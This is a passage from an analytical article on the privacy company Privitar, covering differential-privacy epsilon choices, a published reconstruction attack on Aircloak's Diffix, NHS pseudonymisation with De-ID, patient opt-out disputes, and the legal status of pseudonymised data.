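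Cabot and colleagues acknowledge the danger of fitting a defence too closely to the attacks it was tested on, but reply that Lens combined testing with differential privacy, which does not depend on the type of attack. This answers the concern well when epsilon is small, but at epsilon 20 the guarantee rules out very little. There, e^ε is about 485 million, so a result that was almost impossible without the part-timer's data could be almost certain with it. Abe could lower its chosen epsilon by a safety margin, for example 20 percent, but at epsilon 16 the factor is still almost 9 million. Protection at these levels comes mainly from the tests, and Cabot and colleagues say that the highest passing epsilon is safe only if the attacks are representative.

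Choosing epsilon by looking at the data also undermines the guarantee, which assumes that the noise level does not depend on who is in the data. Without the part-timer, the office's two totals would cover the same 39 people, the differencing attack would disappear, and Abe might choose an epsilon of 100 instead of 20. Anyone who learned the epsilon could then infer whether such a person existed. Ashena and colleagues point out that the noise level is often public, because analysts need to know how accurate their figures are. Privitar recognised this kind of leak when it told customers not to take the salary cap from the data. The test that compares the lowest and highest possible values reduces the problem because it ignores people's actual salaries, but it still depends on who belongs to which group.

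An organisation could instead look at the epsilons others have chosen. Harvard's engineering school describes a public registry of differential privacy in use, with entries from Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office. NIST has proposed hosting it. Comparing epsilons would not leak anything about the organisation's own data, but the entries are self-reported, and an epsilon may not be safe just because it is common.

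### The attack on Diffix

Diffix, a rival product sold by the German company Aircloak, added a little noise to each answer but set no limit on the total epsilon, so analysts could ask an unlimited number of questions. It also suppressed small counts and restricted the query language. Between December 2017 and May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could break Diffix.

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) describes one of the two successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim wanted to find out which of the 827 loans in a Czech bank's table had a particular status. They knew the clients' identification numbers, and they asked for counts over thousands of overlapping, nearly random groups of clients. Diffix added more noise for every condition in a query, so they defined each group with a single condition, based on one digit of a number calculated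 from the client's identification number. This kept the standard deviation of the noise at 4.

They then computed the set of loan statuses that best fitted all the noisy counts. They did this for four ranges of clients, containing between 73 and 142 loans, with 3,500 queries for each range, and recovered every status in all four. Aircloak later reported that it had fixed the weaknesses behind both successful attacks.

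Adding up the epsilons would have shown the danger. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 4 gives a single count an epsilon of about 0.35, which is strong protection, but the total epsilon for 3,500 counts can exceed 1,200.

Lens was better able to resist this attack because its customers fixed the list of statistics in advance, and Canary tested them with the same kind of equation-solving that Cohen and Nissim used against Diffix. Before running any attacks, Lens could also warn customers who wanted too many statistics for the number of people in the data. One example of a risky ratio was 1.5 statistics per person, while the Diffix attack used at least 24. But Canary could only test the figures it was given. If another department published its own totals about the same staff, an attacker could add them to the equations, and Lens would have approved the customer's release without taking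 those totals into account.

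## Banks, health services and the policy debate

In mid-2017 about 70 percent of Privitar's clients were financial companies, du Preez said in The Innovator's *Startup of the Week*. At that share, about five of the seven customers that A-Team Insight counted before May 2018 would have been in finance. HSBC was the first, in 2016, according to SPEEDA Edge, which also describes HSBC and Citi as customers that became investors. HSBC's $7 million investment in 2020 is documented, but Citi does not appear in any announced funding round.

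How the banks used the software is much less clear. In *LORCA member Privitar has closed an $80m Series C funding round*, Plexal says only that Privitar helped Citi and HSBC keep customer data private. Lim writes that HSBC uses the platform to manage and automate its privacy policies. Neither identifies a dataset, a group of analysts or a result, and both accounts come from organisations that were promoting Privitar. Plexal had it on a cybersecurity programme, and Lim was writing for the Singapore agency that had accredited its software. HSBC invested in Privitar after four years as a customer, which is better evidence that the bank found the software useful.

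Privitar at first aimed its products at the largest banks. In January 2019 it joined Plexal's programme, during which it also developed an offering for start-ups under a separate brand.

Lim names the drug company AstraZeneca as a customer alongside HSBC but gives no more detail. StateUp lists AstraZeneca as an investor, but none of the funding announcements, including Plexal's list of Series C investors, mention it. StateUp may have listed a customer as an investor by mistake. StateUp also names the Eastern Academic Health Science Network, which promoted new technology in the health service in the east of England, as a client or partner, but does not describe any use of Privitar's software.

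### One tool for the NHS

Privitar's best-documented customer was NHS Digital, which collected health data in England and released it to researchers and planners until NHS England absorbed it in 2023. NHS Digital's teams had several tools for de-identifying records, so a patient could have unrelated tokens in two datasets, and anyone joining the datasets had to go back to the patient's NHS number.

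The idea of a single de-identification tool predated Privitar's involvement. HSCIC, which later became NHS Digital, had listed an "Enterprise De-identification Solution" among its controls in a review (HSCIC, 2014). In a notice to suppliers, NHS Digital (2017) said it wanted to link data without passing identifiers around, reduce unauthorised access, and be able to re-identify patients where authorised. Digital Health's *NHS Digital seeking de-identification tech for Data Services Platform* (2018) reported that the contract would last two years, but in June 2018 NHS Digital signed a three-year contract with Privitar. According to NHS Digital, Privitar licensed the software and did not handle patient data.

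The service was called De-ID. Its project manager, Stuart Gunson, explained the method in a case study for *Protecting privacy in practice*, the Royal Society's 2019 report on privacy-enhancing technologies. The software deleted names, cut dates of birth to the year and replaced NHS numbers with reversible tokens, using a separate domain for each part of an organisation.

The separate domains got in the way of permitted research, such as joining hospital records from one domain to community-care records from another. With ordinary encryption, the NHS would have to turn a patient's token from the first domain back into an NHS number before making the token for the second, which would expose the number. Privitar's Publisher used partially homomorphic encryption to convert one token directly into the other. Gunson does not name the cipher, but arithmetic like SecureLink's would work. If the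 first domain's token for a number m is mᵃ and the second domain's is mᵇ, raising the first token to the power b/a gives the second. The computer doing the conversion needs only b/a, calculated in the cipher's own arithmetic, and never handles m. The method also worked between separate installations, so the NHS could install the software in several places and still link the results.

The marketing accounts are more favourable to Privitar. Its own case study also describes watermarking and the linking of data from multiple NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, but Gunson mentions no watermarks. StateUp says SecureLink let trusts share data "anonymously", but the data were pseudonymised because the NHS could reverse the tokens.

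Harvey Goldstein and Katie Harron, two researchers at University College London, worried that tokens would make linkage worse. If a hospital records a patient as Smith and a clinic as Smyth, software comparing the names can see that they are probably the same person, but the two tokens have nothing in common. They point out in *‘Pseudonymisation at source’ undermines accuracy of record linkage* that the missed matches may fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups. NHS Digital decided not to pseudonymise routinely before linkage. In the NHS data described in the BHF Data Science Centre's *Patient IDs*, a matching service first tries to identify the patient for each record. If it finds no match, the record gets a one-time identifier, which cannot connect it to the rest of that patient's history.

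UKAuthority's *Health service's ICT organisation agrees deal to develop Privitar software* dates the start of the staged roll-out to 2019. By March 2019, the Royal Society described the NHS as a user of Publisher. The contract record is stronger evidence that the NHS came to depend on the software. According to NHS England's *DSP De-ID Solution*, the first three years cost £4.18 million, and two optional years brought the total to £7.37 million. NHS England then paid £1.7 million for another year because it was upgrading its data platform and could not change software until the upgrade was finished. That extension began on 12 June 2023, two days before Informatica announced its purchase of Privitar.

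If Privitar recorded the income from these NHS payments evenly, they made up roughly half of Privitar Limited's turnover in 2023, about £1.65 million of about £3.2 million.

NHS England has since bought another service, NHS-PET, for use across its data platforms, starting with the Federated Data Platform, which brings together data from different NHS organisations (NHS England's *NHS Privacy Enhancing Technology*). The health-data company IQVIA supplies the service. Like De-ID, NHS-PET can link records and re-identify patients where the rules permit, according to IQVIA's *Paving the way for scalable data privacy and real world impact* (2026).

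### Tokens and the right to opt out

In May 2018, a few weeks before it announced De-ID, the NHS introduced a national opt-out that let patients refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. But the opt-out did not cover anonymised data, and NHS Digital's list of exemptions included pseudonymised data that it released through its formal request process. A patient's refusal could therefore have no effect on data in which the identifiers had been replaced.

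In a comment on Digital Health's report on De-ID (2018), Dr Neil Bhatia wrote that pseudonymised data "remains personal data (under GDPR)". An anonymous reader accused the NHS of calling data de-identified to get round opt-outs. The reader offered no evidence of intent, but de-identified data was exempt from opt-outs. NHS Digital had partly conceded Bhatia's point in a footnote to its own announcement, which describes the data as "still about an individual person" and subject to strict safeguards.

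The campaign group medConfidential had been making the same argument for years. Its coordinator, Phil Booth, opposed care.data, an earlier plan to collect GP records centrally. When NHS England's Tim Kelsey promised that "no one who uses this data will know who you are", Booth answered that pseudonymised data could not guarantee privacy, Out-Law News reported. The NHS abandoned care.data in 2016.

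medConfidential also republishes the NHS's list of data releases in a form that shows whether each one respected opt-outs. An entry for NHS England's use of GP records during the pandemic, in medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, reads: "Opt outs honoured: No - data flow is not identifiable". In a note to a government review, medConfidential (2021) called the opt-out process "broken by design".

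The same dispute stopped a second collection of GP records in 2021. Marden Practice's notice to its surgery patients, *National Opt-Out Facility*, explains that software would replace NHS numbers, full postcodes and birth dates with codes before the data reached NHS Digital, which could convert the codes back. The notice does not name the software, so it may not have been Privitar's. More than a million people opted out, and NHS Digital postponed the scheme, according to ITPro's *NHS Digital delays patient data-sharing plans as millions opt-out*. The conditions for restarting it, listed in *Towards responsible, lawful and ethical data processing*, included a right to opt out after collection and a "Trusted Research Environment", where researchers could work on the data without taking copies away.

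The NHS's most substantial reply to its critics was to control where people used the data. In *Improving our Data Processing Services (DPS)*, NHS Digital set a target of providing at least 80 percent of its data through secure environments by March 2022. It also cited the new research environment as a reason for extending Privitar's contract.

A secure environment protects patients better than tokens alone, because the NHS can record what analysts do and stop them removing files. But an analyst could still recognise a patient by an operation date and an age. The Goldacre Review, a government-commissioned study of health data published in 2022, recommended treating detailed pseudonymised datasets "as if they have name and address in the clear" (quoted by the blogger Chris Beeley). medConfidential (2026) quoted a similar warning to the government that someone who looked up the rest of a person's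 medical record would be breaking the law but might not be caught.

### Privitar as a policy adviser

Privitar had a head of policy, Guy Cohen, before the GDPR began to apply. He argued in A-Team Insight that the GDPR's requirement of privacy by design would force many organisations to change how they operated, and said Privitar could help them evaluate their policies and supply the tools.

Cohen was one of the six members of the working group behind the Royal Society's 2019 report, and the only one from a company selling PETs. The members served as individuals and declared their conflicts of interest, and independent reviewers checked the report. Its recommendations would nevertheless have been good for Privitar's business. The Royal Society wanted government departments to adopt PETs early and research funders to steer companies with a lot of data towards PET start-ups. It also wanted the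 Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, to publish guidance on PETs, and suggested that the National Cyber Security Centre review products and award quality marks to give buyers more confidence.

Singapore already had something similar. Its accreditation scheme assessed whether Privitar's platform did what the company promised. Du Preez told Lim that the agency behind the scheme had also helped simplify purchases by interested government bodies.

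The Royal Society warned in its report that PETs "are not silver bullets" and that nobody should use them to avoid asking whether an analysis is legal or ethical. It judged that k-anonymity, on which Publisher relied, could allow disclosure in some cases, and did not include it among the five PETs it examined. Privitar's case study appeared under homomorphic encryption, which De-ID needed only for converting tokens.

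Privitar also advised official statisticians. Hector Page and Charlie Cabot of Privitar wrote an introduction to differential privacy with Kobbi Nissim, a co-inventor of the method, for the National Statistician's Quality Review of December 2018. Cabot was also an inventor of Privitar's Lens, and the company stood to gain if statistical agencies adopted the method. The Royal Society rated differential privacy as at the pilot stage and noted that choosing the level of protection took expertise, the problem Lens was meant to solve.

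Demand was slow to come. In 2018 Theresa Stadler gave a talk for Privitar called *Why are organisations slow to adopt PETs?*, using differential privacy as its example. *Differential Privacy for Government Agencies* (2021) still found limited enthusiasm for the method among statistical offices, and attributed this partly to research that tended to ignore everyday problems such as missing data.

In July 2021, while the ICO was replacing its 2012 code on anonymisation, Privitar and Bristows published their guide to the law. They listed the definition of personal data and the question of whether there was "a realistic possibility of an attacker" among the "issues with the UK approach". Both points affect how much protection a dataset needs before the law stops applying to it. A clear and achievable standard would have made software like Privitar's worth more, because customers could expect a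 definite legal benefit from buying it.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had found that privacy worries made public bodies reluctant to share useful data. Its *Privacy enhancing technologies for trustworthy use of data* (2021) suggested that PETs could help manage the risk. In June 2023 the ICO published the guidance the Royal Society had asked for. It encouraged organisations that share large amounts of sensitive data to consider PETs, but did not treat their use as proof of compliance. Common standards were still missing, and the Royal Society's *Public sector needs to adopt Privacy Enhancing Technologies to unlock lifesaving data* (2023) called for them again.

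### Whether protected data should get lighter treatment

Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) cost money, and a company that installs them may get little in return if the law treats its data as before. Lighter legal duties would give the company a reason to pay for PETs, and would also help researchers who receive records without names and have no practical way to contact the patients.

Kaitlin Asrow and Spiro Samonas (2021), of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, warn that companies may use PETs for processing that the law would not otherwise allow. They also point out a conflict with people's rights over their data. A bank that can no longer tell which record belongs to a customer cannot show it to her or delete it. The same problem arose with the NHS opt-out, where patients lost a choice because the NHS had removed their identifiers.

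The EU's Court of Justice ruled on part of this dispute in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the information needed to match the codes to people. Some of the people who had commented complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

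The court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments could be anonymous in Deloitte's hands if it had no realistic means of identifying who wrote them. But the SRB could identify those people, so it had to tell them about Deloitte when it collected their comments, even if the comments were later anonymous to Deloitte.

Some NHS bodies already reasoned similarly. South Yorkshire ICB, which plans local health services, considers that pseudonymisation "effectively anonymises" the patient records it receives, because only a separate NHS office holds the key. British courts do not have to follow the 2025 ruling. Even under that ruling, the ICB's lack of a key would not be enough to make the records anonymous, because a detailed health record, like Ruth's bank record, can identify someone without one.

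The ICO's March 2025 anonymisation guidance takes account of this by accepting that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, but only if the chance of identification is sufficiently remote. The organisation has to consider whether someone could single people out, link their records or infer facts about them, and what a determined outsider without special skills could discover. This is a sensible basis for lighter treatment because it depends on the data and who has access to them, so installing Publisher would not be enough by itself.

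In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the change in February 2026, arguing that it would narrow the definition of personal data more than the court had. An earlier British bill would also have narrowed the definition, but it lapsed at the 2024 election, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not revive the proposal.
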